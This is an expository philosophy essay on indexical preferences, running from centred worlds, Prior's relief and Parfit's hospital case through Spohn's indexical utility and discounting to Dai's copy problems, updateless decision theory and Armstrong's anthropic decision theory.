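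The gods can have desires of this kind too. Suppose both think that life on the tallest mountain is better. Each can then hope that he is the god who lives there. This hope doesn't favour one possible world over another, because each god already knows which world is actual, and that world contains both mountains and both gods. A god who doesn't know where he lives can hope that he is already on the tallest mountain without wanting anything to change. He might well want a different world, in which the two gods had swapped places, if he discovered that he lived on the coldest mountain.

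*Selfless Desires* (Nolan 2005) gives a more human version, in which two amnesiacs, D and E, wake up in hospital wards that look exactly alike. Each learns that he is one of the two, that E will probably recover smoothly, and that D has hours of painful surgery ahead. Each wants not to be D. Describing this desire using only names gets it wrong for both men, because D would want D not to be D, which is impossible, and E would want E not to be D, which is trivially true. Yet the two men seem to have the same desire, and it is satisfied only for E.

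### Relief that something is over

Someone can know when every event happens and still not know what time it is now, just as the gods do not know which mountain they are on. Nolan's example is an insomniac who knows that she will lie awake from midnight until dawn and wonders what time it is, but could not work it out from any further fact about the night.

The philosopher Arthur Prior had used a desire-like attitude to make a similar point in 1959. Someone who has just finished a painful experience says "Thank goodness that's over". Prior thought that this person is thankful that the experience is past, and that a description of events by their dates leaves this fact out. The person isn't thankful that the experience ended on a particular date, since he may have known the date for weeks without feeling any relief. Prior also saw no reason why anyone would be thankful that the end of the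 experience coincides with the remark.

One can accept Prior's observation about relief without accepting his view of time. Nolan describes a way to treat "now" as a case of "I". If the subject of a desire is strictly a momentary stage of a person, then a desire for the train to come soon is a desire that little time separate the train's arrival from *me*, the present stage. Nolan adopts this analysis for the sake of argument and adds that, if it fails, an account of attitudes will have to include both the self and the time. A centred world marks an individual and a time, so it can represent relief on either view. Anna occupies one position in the world's history before the experience is over and another afterwards, and she prefers the later one. This identifies what her relief is about, but Prior could still ask why that preference is reasonable.

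The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how strong such preferences can be. A patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. The operation has to be done without anaesthetic, and the staff then give patients a drug that makes them forget it. The nurse knows the facts about two patients but not which of them he is. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday, the longest on record. The other will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would hope to be the first patient, and he expected most people to agree.

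If the patient wanted only to have as little pain as possible in his life as a whole, he would hope to be the second patient, with one hour of pain instead of ten. That would already be an indexical preference, because both patients exist in the same world and he would care which of them he is. He actually hopes to be the first patient, because he also cares whether the pain is past or future. By tomorrow both operations will be over, and he may then wish he had been the patient with the shorter one, even though only his position in the hospital's history will have changed.

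### Utility on centred worlds

The formal proposal is to let a utility function assign numbers to centred worlds instead of worlds. Write (w, i, t) for the world w with individual i and time t marked in it, and

u(w, i, t)

for how good it is, by the agent's lights, to be i at t in w. An ordinary utility function over worlds is the special case in which u has the same value for every individual and time in a given world. Lewis's own version, as Nolan notes, assigns credences and values to possible individuals. An agent's beliefs then include how likely she thinks it is that she is each of them.

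Jeffrey's averaging formula works as before, with sets of centred worlds in place of sets of worlds. Suppose a god assigns a desirability of 10 to being on the tallest mountain and 4 to being on the coldest, and thinks the two are equally likely. The desirability of his situation, as far as he knows, is 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7. Learning that he lives on the tallest mountain would be good news because it would raise this to 10, even though it would tell him nothing new about his world.

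Centred worlds may also help with some puzzles about choice. In an example from Amartya Sen, you would be delighted if the host of a garden party assigned you the most comfortable chair, but you wouldn't rush to take it yourself. Sen proposed that a person's preference relation depends on who is choosing. Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, would rather keep one preference relation and put the difference into the things it ranks. Part of the difference is in history, since someone who takes a chair does something that someone who is given it does not. But Ferrante thinks the first-person perspective matters too. Sen, who won the 1998 Nobel prize in economics, might be pleased for the winner of that prize to have the best chair but uneasy at the thought "I am taking the best chair", even though he is the winner.

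This comparison doesn't quite isolate the first person. Someone else could have won the prize, so "the prize winner takes the best chair" is true in a different set of worlds from "Amartya Sen takes the best chair", and we don't need centred worlds to describe a preference between the two. The crucial comparison is between "Amartya Sen takes the best chair" and "I take the best chair", as Sen would think it. Ferrante admits that the common-sense view of that comparison is less clear.

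Rules that refer to the person who follows them, which philosophers call *agent-relative*, are a clearer case. Many people believe that each of us should keep our own promises, and that this is different from making sure that as many promises as possible are kept. Suppose Ben will break two promises unless Anna prevents it by breaking one of hers. Let the utility of a centred world be minus the number of promises that the marked individual breaks in it.

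| World | Broken by Anna | Broken by Ben | Utility with Anna marked | Utility with Ben marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps her promise | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Anna breaks her promise | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Someone who wanted as few broken promises as possible, whoever made them, would prefer the second world, which has one broken promise instead of two. Under the agent-relative rule, Anna prefers the first world and Ben the second. They use the same utility function but rank the worlds differently because they occupy different positions in them. As long as Anna knows who she is, she could get the same result from a preference that the person called Anna break few promises. But that preference would misdirect her if she forgot her name, and stating her preference that way would obscure that she and Ben follow the same rule.

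Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, call this kind of morality "egocentric consequentialism". It judges an act by how far it results in the agent herself realising some good property, such as honesty or keeping promises. They distinguish a version concerned with her whole life from one concerned with what she does at the time of action. The first version allows Anna to break a promise today if that will stop her breaking two tomorrow. The second does not, so its utility function must depend on the time as well as the person.

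### Could desires be beliefs about the good?

Hájek and Pettit discuss promises in the course of a dispute about whether desire is independent of belief. David Hume held that no belief rationally requires a desire. One way to disagree is to say that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Lewis put this claim into Jeffrey's framework and refuted it. With desirabilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the claim is that for every proposition A there is a proposition G, which we can read as "A is good", such that

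Des(A) = P(G)

whatever the agent's beliefs happen to be. If this is to survive her learning that A is true, it must also be the case that Des(A) = P(G | A), because A's desirability depends only on what is likely if A is true. So P(G) must always equal P(G | A). But one can change P(G) without changing P(G | A), by moving probability between cases in which A is false. Let A be the proposition that Anna practises tonight.

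| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She practises, and practising is good | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| She practises, and practising is not good | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| She doesn't practise, and practising is good | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| She doesn't practise, and practising is not good | 0.2 | 0.1 |

At first P(G) is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and P(G | A) is 0.3/0.5, which is also 0.6. After the change P(G) is 0.7, but P(G | A) is still 0.6, and so is the desirability of practising. Anna has become more confident that practising is good without wanting it any more than before. The claim still fails if we replace strict equality with near-equality or proportionality, since the gap can be large in either direction.

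Lewis's refutation assumes that G stays the same while Anna's beliefs change. Hájek and Pettit call the way around this assumption the *indexicality loophole*. If "good" is indexical, so that the proposition it expresses depends on the user's state of mind, then a change in Anna's probabilities may also change which proposition "practising is good" expresses. The new proposition may have a probability of 0.6. Lewis's argument doesn't refute this indexical view, which claims only that each state of mind has a suitable G, rather than that a single G works for every state of mind.

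Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any desirability, some proposition has a matching probability, but nothing would make that proposition mean that practising is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some serious moral theories make "good" or "right" vary in this way. According to one, "this is good" means that the speaker approves of it. Others hold that the right act for a person is the one with the best expected results according to her own probabilities, so the content of "this is right for me" changes when her probabilities do. Egocentric consequentialism can take this form too, because Anna may be unsure which act would keep her promise, or even what she promised.

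An indexical "good" seems to make disagreement impossible. If Anna calls practising good and Ben denies it, she reports her approval and he reports his disapproval, and both may be correct. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that someone has gone wrong. Their reply is plausible for "right" when the difference comes from unequal information, since Anna and Ben can then learn from each other. The reply is less convincing when they have the same information but approve of different things.

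The loophole also depends on a different kind of indexicality from the one in the gods' hopes. It requires a word whose content changes with the speaker's beliefs, though that content may be an ordinary set of worlds each time. Switching to centred worlds wouldn't be enough, because the arithmetic in the table still applies if G is a fixed set of centred worlds. So a defender of indexical preferences can accept Lewis's refutation, and someone can use the loophole without believing that anyone ranks positions within a world.

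### Doubts about whether "I" is special

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), deny that indexical attitudes form a special category. Ofra Magidor takes a similar view in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015). Sceptics usually argue that Perry's shopper is just another instance of a puzzle raised by the logician Gottlob Frege. Suppose Lois Lane does not know that Clark Kent is Superman. If she thinks Superman is in danger, she may do nothing to help Clark Kent, who is standing beside her. Whether she acts depends on how she thinks of him, and neither way of thinking of him involves the word "I". The shopper also thinks of himself in two ways, so perhaps his case needs no separate theory.

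Torre and Weber reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that the two puzzles differ. Lois would no longer be ignorant if we told her an objective fact, that Clark Kent is Superman. Objective facts alone would not have helped the shopper, who also needed to know that he was the person they were about. Frege explained cases like Lois's by distinguishing what one thinks about from the way one thinks of it, which he called a *sense*. Anyone can think of Superman the way Lois does, but only Perry can think of Perry the way he does when he thinks "I". Torre and Weber also argue that each puzzle can arise without the other.

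The sceptic has an answer to the case of the two gods, which seems to be the best evidence for Torre and Weber's position. On the usual view, a set of possible worlds can't distinguish "Clark Kent is Superman" from "Clark Kent is Clark Kent", because both are true in the same worlds. A person could therefore know every proposition in Lewis's sense and still, like Lois, not know that Clark Kent is Superman. Lewis conceded that sets of worlds are too coarse for some purposes, since they also fail to distinguish believing that 2 + 2 = 4 from believing that 123 + 456 = 579. He set the problem aside because he suspected it had little to do with beliefs about oneself.

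It can be no comfort to the gods, however, to describe their world more finely.

Even a god who knew every name and description of everything in his world, and knew which names and descriptions applied to the same thing, would not thereby know which god he was. A sceptic can still doubt that such gods are possible, and Lewis does little more than assert that they are.

For desires, much of this dispute is about whether a distinction that both sides need belongs in what is desired or in how the person thinks of it. Nolan considers the suggestion that D's wish not to be D is the wish that D not be D. It would then have the same content as the wish of an eccentric logician who dislikes D and hopes that D will turn out not to be identical to himself. Nolan replies that, whatever one says about content, the two wishes are different psychological states and lead to different behaviour. A sceptic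 can agree and say that D and the logician want the same thing but think of it differently. A theory of preference that ignores ways of thinking will then still misdescribe D.

### Whether it is Friday

A more practical objection comes from the exchange about Friday under nostalgebraist's post. One commenter proposed that preferences range over sets of possible worlds. Another agreed, but pointed out that "It's Friday" doesn't correspond to any such set. A world contains many Fridays and many other days, so the sentence is true or false only at a position in a world. "When it's Friday, I try to check the mail" does correspond to a set once we settle who "I" is, namely the worlds where that person tries to check the mail on Fridays.

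The first commenter replied that both sentences contain indexicals, and suggested evaluating them relative to a "person moment", a person's complete mental state at a time. Someone's present mental state may occur on a Friday in some worlds and on a Thursday in others, and he may not know which kind of world he is in. Relative to that mental state, "It's Friday" does pick out a set of worlds, those in which the state occurs on a Friday. The second commenter answered that a world contains the mental states of many people at many times, and that nothing in the world itself selects one of them.

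He went on to argue that only worlds should be ranked. Decisions affect what the world contains, but not which position in it a person occupies. A calendar tells a person what day it is, and by following a policy such as checking the mail on Fridays, he uses that information to affect the world. Different people, and the same person at different times, all affect the same world. He therefore saw little sense in preferences that change with a person's position in a world when the world itself stays the same.

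He is right that no choice could move a god from one mountain to the other if the world is to stay as it is. But indexical preferences can guide choices. Anna can't become Ben, but she can keep or break her promise, and which of the two worlds she prefers depends on her being Anna. Once her position is fixed, the utility function on centred worlds ranks worlds for her. And on the mental account, preferences don't have to guide choices. Prior's relief, the patient's hope and the ticket holder's preference for winning the lottery all concern things that nobody can choose.

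The commenter's point about sharing a world is stronger. Suppose Anna always prefers practising scales tomorrow to practising them today. Her utility function on centred worlds never changes, but she puts the scales off every day and never practises. She might dislike that outcome every day. If she ranked only worlds, and ranked them the same way each day, she would not have this conflict with herself. The conflict gives her a reason to want different preferences, but it is not evidence that she lacks the ones she has.

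### Worlds without oneself

A ranking of centred worlds can represent everything that a ranking of worlds can, provided there is always someone to put at the centre. Nolan argues that many desires don't meet this condition. For example, some people wish they had never been born. Lewis would represent a desire by the set of possible individuals who have the property the person wants to have, but no possible individual has the property of not existing in its own world. The wish would then have an impossible object, even though the person could have never existed. Wishing to stop existing is different, because many possible individuals exist for a while and then stop existing.

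Suppose a person wishes she had never been born. Nolan denies that the object of her wish could be the set of inhabitants of worlds where she is absent, because on Lewis's account, wanting to be one of them is wanting to be someone or something else. Even a world without people has an inhabitant, since Lewis counts every world as an inhabitant of itself, but she doesn't want to be a world.

Lewis could also question whether such desires exist. He took a desire to be a state that plays a certain part in causing behaviour, and nobody can bring it about that she never existed. Nolan answers that the desire could show itself in other ways, for instance in resentment towards one's parents. Someone who believed that time travellers can change the past might even pay a fraud with a supposed time machine to erase her.

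The wish never to have been born may be rare, but Nolan finds the same difficulty in ordinary concern for others. He much prefers a world in which his parents live happily together and find that they can't have children to one in which they are kidnapped and tortured to death six months before he would have been conceived, though he exists in neither. Many people likewise prefer that the Axis powers lose the Second World War, even if they themselves would then never have been born. These preferences are easy to state as rankings of worlds, and the difficulty comes from insisting on a centre.

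Nolan would rather give up Lewis's single category of objects than explain such desires away. A simple repair is to let the domain of preference contain both centred worlds and worlds with no centre. Anna could then rank being herself in this world against a world where she never exists. This makes the theory less uniform and creates a problem for Jeffrey's formula. Anna is certain that she exists, so she gives every world without her a probability of zero, and the formula's weights are undefined for a set made up entirely of such worlds, though she can still rank the worlds individually.

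Anna's choices would rarely reveal the difference, because she exists in every world she could bring about. A utility function restricted to centred worlds that contain Anna would predict her choices just as well. It would omit only her attitudes to worlds she could never have chosen, including the one in which she never existed and her parents were happy.

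## Turning indexical preferences into preferences over worlds

Someone who knows who she is and what day it is can restate an indexical preference as an ordinary one by replacing "I" with a name and "now" with a date. If Anna wants her fee today, and today is 8 November, she prefers worlds in which Anna receives it on 8 November. Restating preferences can show that people who seemed to agree want different things. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) imagines two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Their preferences differ once "my country" is replaced with the name of each country. It is less clear how to restate a preference when the person doesn't know the date, or when two people in the same world have an equal claim to be "me".

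### Not knowing the date

Spohn (2024), in *Indexical utility*, gives a rule for someone who has lost track of the date. Let u(τ) be the utility to Anna of receiving $100 τ days from now, and let v(t) be the utility of receiving it on the date t. If she is sure that t is τ days away, v(t) equals u(τ). Otherwise v(t) is an average, weighted by her beliefs about what day it is:

v(t) = the sum, over all τ, of P(t is τ days from now) × u(τ)

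Suppose $100 has a utility of 10 for Anna if she gets it today and 9 if she gets it tomorrow. A concert hall will pay her $100 on 8 November, and she thinks today is equally likely to be the 7th or the 8th. The utility of being paid on 8 November is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5.

Spohn derives the rule from Jeffrey's averaging formula. Here, "Anna gets $100 on 8 November" is true if she gets it today and today is the 8th, or if she gets it tomorrow and tomorrow is the 8th. Jeffrey's formula averages the utilities of the two cases, weighting each by its probability given that she gets the money on the 8th. Spohn needs two independence assumptions to reduce this formula to the simpler rule.

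One assumption is that the date adds nothing to the value of the money. This fails if Anna's rent is due on the 8th, because $100 today is then worth more to her if today is the 8th. The other is that supposing the money comes on the 8th doesn't change her beliefs about what day it is. This can also fail, although Spohn finds it hard to see how a fact about a dated payment could be evidence about the present. If Anna knows she has just received the only payment she will get, she can infer from "the payment comes on 8 November" that today is the 8th. Jeffrey's formula then gives 10, while the simplified rule still gives 9.5.

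The rule also works in only one direction. Spohn shows that if it holds, the utility of "$100 today" can't in general be an average of the utilities of "$100 on the 7th" and "$100 on the 8th". An average of unequal numbers is lower than the highest of them, so if each set of utilities consisted of averages of the other, the highest number in each would have to be lower than the highest in the other, which is impossible. Both rules hold only if the agent is certain of the date or doesn't care when she gets the money.

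In Spohn's view, neither kind of utility is always more basic. A man who wants to attend a meeting at noon will want to attend it now once he realises that it is noon. A man who is hungry now and knows that it is noon can conclude that he wants to eat at noon. When people value things less the later they come, however, Spohn takes the indexical utilities to be the constant ones. If a man values $100 in a week at 10 and $100 in six days at 11, then a $100 payment due on 8 November is worth 10 to him on 1 November and 11 on 2 November, although he has learned nothing and his tastes are the same. In 2015 experiments that Spohn cites, Yoram Halevy found that only 45 to 60 per cent of subjects had preferences that stayed constant in this sense.

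### Can ignorance of the date fix the discount rate?

Discounting is *exponential* if each further day of delay reduces a good's value by the same proportion. The usual argument for it is that any other pattern lets preferences reverse merely because time passes. Suppose $100 is worth 10 to Ben if he gets it today, 8 if he gets it tomorrow and 7.2 if he gets it the day after, so the first day of delay reduces its value by 20 per cent and the second by only 10. He can have $100 on Tuesday or a larger sum, worth 1.2 times as much to him, on Wednesday. On Monday the options are worth 8 and 8.64, so he prefers to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 10 and 9.6, so he would pay a little to switch. If he discounted by 20 per cent for each day, the options would be worth 8 and 7.68 on Monday and 10 and 9.6 on Tuesday, and he would prefer the $100 both times.

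Spohn offers a new argument for the same conclusion, based on uncertainty about the date. Suppose Ben thinks a particular date is equally likely to be today or tomorrow. By Spohn's rule, $100 on that date is worth 9 to him and $100 one day later is worth 7.6, so the extra day reduces the value by about 15.6 per cent. Spohn reasons that Ben knows the true rate is either 20 or 10 per cent, and that being unsure of the date gives him no reason to use a third rate. Spohn therefore assumes that the rate under uncertainty must equal one of the rates under certainty.

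Write a, b and c for the utilities of the good today, tomorrow and the day after, and x for the probability that the date is today. If the value under uncertainty shrinks in the ratio b/a, then

xb + (1 − x)c = (b/a) × (xa + (1 − x)b)

The terms whose only coefficient is x cancel, which leaves c/b = b/a, so the two rates are equal. Repeating the argument for later days gives exponential discounting. Choosing c/b as the ratio under uncertainty gives the same result.

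The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. Under Spohn's rule, the ratio lies strictly between b/a and c/b when those differ and Ben is uncertain, so requiring it to equal one of them amounts to requiring that the two be equal. Spohn admits that the assumption doesn't follow from his rule, but denies that it begs the question, because the rule is needed as well. Yet Ben's 15.6 per cent is no stranger than Anna's 9.5, which nobody would reject on the grounds that the payment is really worth either 10 or 9. Spohn is unsure how much his argument adds to the older ones.

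The older argument is also more useful for understanding conversion. Someone who discounts at a constant rate has an indexical preference, since how much she cares about a date depends on how far it is from now. But each passing day multiplies the values of all future dates by the same number, so her ranking of what can still happen never changes. One could replace her preference with a ranking of worlds that gives each calendar date a fixed weight, and she would make the same choices. No such ranking exists for Ben, because he ranks the same two payments one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday.

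### When both positions are occupied

We can easily treat Anna's uncertainty about the date as uncertainty about which world she is in. In some worlds she has this confused thought on the 7th and in others on the 8th, and only one of these possibilities is actual. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that averaging can violate the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory when every position one might be in is occupied.

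The axiom says that, for any alternatives A, B and C and any probability p above zero, an agent prefers A to B if and only if she prefers a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C to the same lottery with B in place of A. If you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, adding the same chance of ending up in Amsterdam instead to both options shouldn't reverse your preference. Only one of the three trips will happen, so they can't affect one another. This reasoning lets us work out the utility of an act in each possible world separately and then take the average.

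In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep. The original and the copy wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons, and neither knows which one they are. Button A gives vaccine A to the person who presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works. Suppose also that exactly one of the vaccines works, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The two of you think alike, so you will press the same button.

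| Button | The original gets | The copy gets | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | vaccine A | vaccine A | 1/2 |
| B | vaccine B | vaccine B | 1/2 |
| C | vaccine A | vaccine B | 1 |

You should obviously press C, but treating "I am the original" as an ordinary event with probability 1/2 gives the wrong answer. Button C then looks like a lottery that gives you vaccine A or vaccine B with equal probability. Since you have no preference between the two vaccines, by the independence axiom you should have no preference between this lottery and getting vaccine B for certain. This reasoning fails because both outcomes occur, one in each room, and you care about how they combine.

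Dai saw no way to fix the calculation by redescribing the consequences. "I get vaccine A" has no definite utility, because its value depends on what the other person gets. "Both of us get vaccine A" has a definite utility, but it describes the whole situation, so the probability of being the original no longer enters into the decision. Treating the two people as players in a game also gives the right answer without using that probability.

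This is an objection to a method of calculation rather than to ranking worlds. Unlike selfish people who have been copied, the people in the rooms want the same thing, even though they don't know who they are. A ranking of worlds can express what they want by placing worlds in which at least one of them is immune above worlds in which neither is.

### An egoist with a copy

A comment by Dai (2011) in *Where do selfish values come from?* gives a simple case of this kind. An egoist is about to be copied. One of the two resulting people will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other.

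| | The chooser takes 1 | The chooser gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the egoist before copying | 1 | 2 |
| Value to the chooser | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the other copy | 0 | 2 |

Before copying, the egoist regards both people as his future selves, and he would like the chooser to give. If he thinks of himself as having an even chance of becoming either one, the values in the first row shrink to 0.5 and 1, but their order stays the same. After copying, the chooser is as selfish as before and takes the 1 unit for himself. (The case does depend on how the egoist thinks of his future. If he cared only about his original body and knew that it would do the choosing, he would want the chooser to take the unit.)

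An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would not choose to replace its own values or decision rule. The egoist is not, because before the copying he would, if he could, make his two successors care about each other as much as about themselves. They would then rank worlds by their total pleasure, without reference to "me". One can therefore convert the egoist's preference into a ranking of worlds, but that ranking does not translate what the chooser wants. A translation would have to describe the chooser in a way that didn't fit his copy, perhaps by his room, and the copy would need a different description. The resulting two rankings would conflict, and the egoist would have wanted neither ranking.

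Dai's post describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The simplest is to make it value only its own perceptions. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises the reward it observes, works this way. The second is to give the agent a fixed ranking of worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent itself, so that it cares about whoever fits the description. This would suit *updateless decision theory*, Dai's proposal that an agent choose a single policy for all situations, using the probabilities it had before it observed anything. The third is to have the agent start out caring about everyone and, whenever it observes something, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, so that it becomes more selfish as it learns more about its own position.

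According to Dai, only the fixed ranking among these designs is reflectively consistent, and humans can't be built that way because nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. One commenter replied that a brain needs only a way of pointing to itself. A computer can store the position of some data in its memory without storing a description of the data, and the stored position still works if the computer is moved to another room. This may well explain how people can be selfish, but it doesn't produce a ranking of worlds. As the commenter noted, the same position refers to different data on a different computer. After copying, the egoists would have identical pointers in their brains, but each pointer would refer to the man whose brain it was in, just as the word "me" refers to whoever says it.

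Dai also doubts that a selfish human who noticed the problem would know what to do about it. An artificial agent that found its values changing with its observations would freeze them, because no other option would be better by its present standards. A person might instead conclude that the changes were a mistake and try to rewind his values to an earlier stage. If he went back to before his first observation, he would no longer be selfish. Or he might keep his unstable way of deciding because he values not becoming too alien. Freezing and rewinding both produce a stable ranking of worlds, but the rankings are very different, so he can't choose between them on the basis of stability alone.

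### Is "I" to blame, or learning from evidence?

Dai (2023) writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that "[i]ndexical values are not reflectively consistent." Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this problem only by requiring a utility function that doesn't allow for such values, although humans seem to have them. One objection is that other values are also unstable if the agent updates, meaning that it revises its probabilities on new evidence and acts on the revised ones.

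The usual test case is *counterfactual mugging*. A being that predicts people's behaviour perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the being asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Now the coin lands tails. An agent that updates gives heads a probability of zero, sees that paying will cost $100 and bring in nothing, and refuses. Dai uses this problem to show that two of his selfish designs are unstable. An agent that values only its perceptions refuses because it now knows it is in the tails world. An agent that stops caring about people with different observations refuses because it no longer cares about anyone who saw heads.

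But this result doesn't require selfishness. Suppose Anna cares only about how many trees there are in the world, and every dollar she has plants one. Before the toss, she would bind herself to pay if she could, since that policy yields 4,950 more trees on average. After tails, paying would mean 100 fewer trees, so she refuses. Her ranking of worlds never changes and contains no "I" or "now", so the objection is correct about this case. Counterfactual mugging by itself therefore can't show that indexical values cause the result.

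The copying case can separate the two causes because it contains no coin toss. Before the copying, everyone knows exactly what the world will contain, including the choice that one copy will face. Afterwards, the chooser learns only that he is the one who faces it. Someone who wants as much pleasure in the world as possible will give the 2 units whether or not he updates.

| Agent | Asked for $100 after tails | Choosing after being copied |
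|---|---|---|
| Wants the most trees or pleasure overall, and updates | refuses, against its earlier wish | gives 2, as it wished earlier |
| Wants the most overall, and keeps to its earlier policy | pays | gives 2 |
| Egoist who updates | refuses, against his earlier wish | takes 1, against his earlier wish |
| Egoist who keeps to his earlier policy | pays | gives 2 |

Learning about the world is enough to cause the conflict over the $100, but the conflict between the copies arises only if the agent cares about his own position and acts on what he learns about it. An egoist can avoid this second conflict by ignoring which copy he is, but he then stops acting on his selfishness and behaves exactly like someone who cares about both copies equally.

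Dai's sentence therefore needs a qualification. Indexical values lead to instability when an agent ranks the same options differently from different positions and can foresee this. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate also has indexical values, but her ranking of the same future payments never changes as time passes, so she has no reason to change herself.

The two causes are harder to separate in the agent that stops caring about people with different observations. It treats evidence about the coin as a reason to care about fewer people, so its updating is a change in its values. One could similarly describe Anna's refusal as a preference for trees in *this* world over trees in a world where the coin landed heads. If "this world" counts as an indexical, every agent that updates has an indexical preference. But that preference is between possible worlds and requires no marked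 individual, whereas the two egoists disagree about a single world.

### Whether instability is a mistake

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, thinks the conflict between copies is a failure of rationality. In her reply to Dai, she argued that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies. She compared the egoist to someone who discounts as Ben does. Ben's selves disagree across times, and the egoist's disagree across places. In her view, rational agents should be able to settle both kinds of disagreement by negotiating with themselves.

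This is good advice for an egoist who knows that he will be copied. It helps less if the chooser wakes up without having made any commitment. He can't negotiate with the other copy, who has no choice to make and so nothing to offer. If both copies had the same choice, they could do better by agreeing to give, since each would get 2 units if both gave and only 1 if both took. But the lone chooser can only lose by giving, so he needs some other reason to be bound by a promise that his predecessor never made.

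Wanting to be different doesn't always show that something is wrong with one's present decisions either. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of a theory closely related to UDT, recalls the standard view that being irrational can be an advantage. Stormy is thinking of blackmailing Donald. Once she has threatened him, he does better to pay than to refuse and reveal the blackmail, because revealing it would also make his own indiscretion public. But if she knew that he would irrationally refuse, she would never threaten him. Donald therefore has a reason to want to be the kind of person who refuses, but on the standard view it is still rational to pay once he has been threatened. Similarly, one could say that the egoist should change his values before copying if he can, and that a chooser who still has the old values makes no mistake in taking the unit.

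Dai returned to the problem in 2024, in an exchange under Anthony DiGiovanni's post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (EDT is evidential decision theory, the theory that acts should be judged by what they are evidence for). He argued that if agents who foresee such conflicts remove their indexical values, most agents ever to exist will lack them, and it would be strange if nearly everyone had abandoned the correct way of valuing things. DiGiovanni replied that those agents had predecessors who bound them, whereas nobody has bound him. He cited the philosopher Brian Hedden, who points out that several people can all act rationally and still produce a result that is worse for each of them, and who doesn't think the successive stages of one person's life should be held to a higher standard.

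Dai asked why one should stop at the present self. Suppose DiGiovanni resolved to follow the policy that looked best to him in 2024. He could later reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea, and act as if he had. Another participant asked whether anyone would want to give his ten-year-old self such power. I think this is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to derive a ranking of worlds from an indexical preference, because the ranking depends on which of the person's positions one starts from, and the person would choose whichever position he was in at the time.

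### What a ticket is worth to someone with copies

Armstrong's paper also converts indexical problems into choices of policy, and shows how much the result depends on what people want for their copies. In one version of his main example, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two exactly similar people in identical rooms. Each person it creates can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and must decide the highest price x worth paying.

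Philosophers usually approach such cases by asking how confident the person should be that the coin landed tails. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she was bound to find that someone existed. "Thirders" answer 2/3, because two of the three positions she might occupy are in the tails world. Armstrong avoids the question by using only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, the fact that exactly similar people will decide alike, and what those people care about.

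Suppose that each person wants the sum of everyone's winnings to be as large as possible. On heads one buyer loses x, and on tails two buyers gain 1 − x each, so the expected value of a policy of buying is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive as long as x is below 2/3. If they care about the average instead, the second buyer adds nothing, and the expected value is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

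which is positive as long as x is below 1/2. People who sum over copies therefore bet like thirders and people who average bet like halfers, although they agree about the coin.

The averager's limit also depends on who else she counts, even though her beliefs about the coin stay the same. With n other people in the population, the limit is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 1/2 when n is 0, about 0.64 when n is 8, and approaches 2/3 as n grows.

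To justify these policies, Armstrong first imagines an earlier person who foresees the experiment and commits her successors to the policy she prefers. He then argues that it makes no difference whether she existed, since the choices and their consequences are the same either way. This argument doesn't work for selfish people, because each wants everything for herself. They disagree about which worlds are better, so an earlier person couldn't commit them all to a shared goal.

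When he first circulated the theory in 2011, Armstrong set the selfish limit at 1/2, because on tails a selfish buyer gains 1 − x, just as the average does. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a post by a writer using the name Beluga, defends 2/3. Beluga imagines that a gnome sits in each of the two rooms before the toss and takes on the goals of anyone who appears there. On tails a person is certain to appear in the gnome's room, and on heads the chance is 1/2. A gnome that sees a person can therefore apply ordinary probability theory:

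P(tails | a person appears) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

It would advise her to pay up to 2/3, and Beluga sees no reason for a selfish person to ignore this advice.

In his 2017 version, Armstrong accepts both limits, for different kinds of selfishness. Let Sleeping Beauty and Snow White be the two people the machine might create, and suppose that on heads it creates one of them, each with equal probability. The table shows how Sleeping Beauty values buying.

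| Outcome | Probability | Sum | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price worth paying | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A *physically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares only about the person with her body, so Snow White's loss does not matter to her. A *psychologically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares about whoever has her mind, so she cares about Snow White if only Snow White exists. On tails she cares only about herself, even though Snow White's mind is just like hers.

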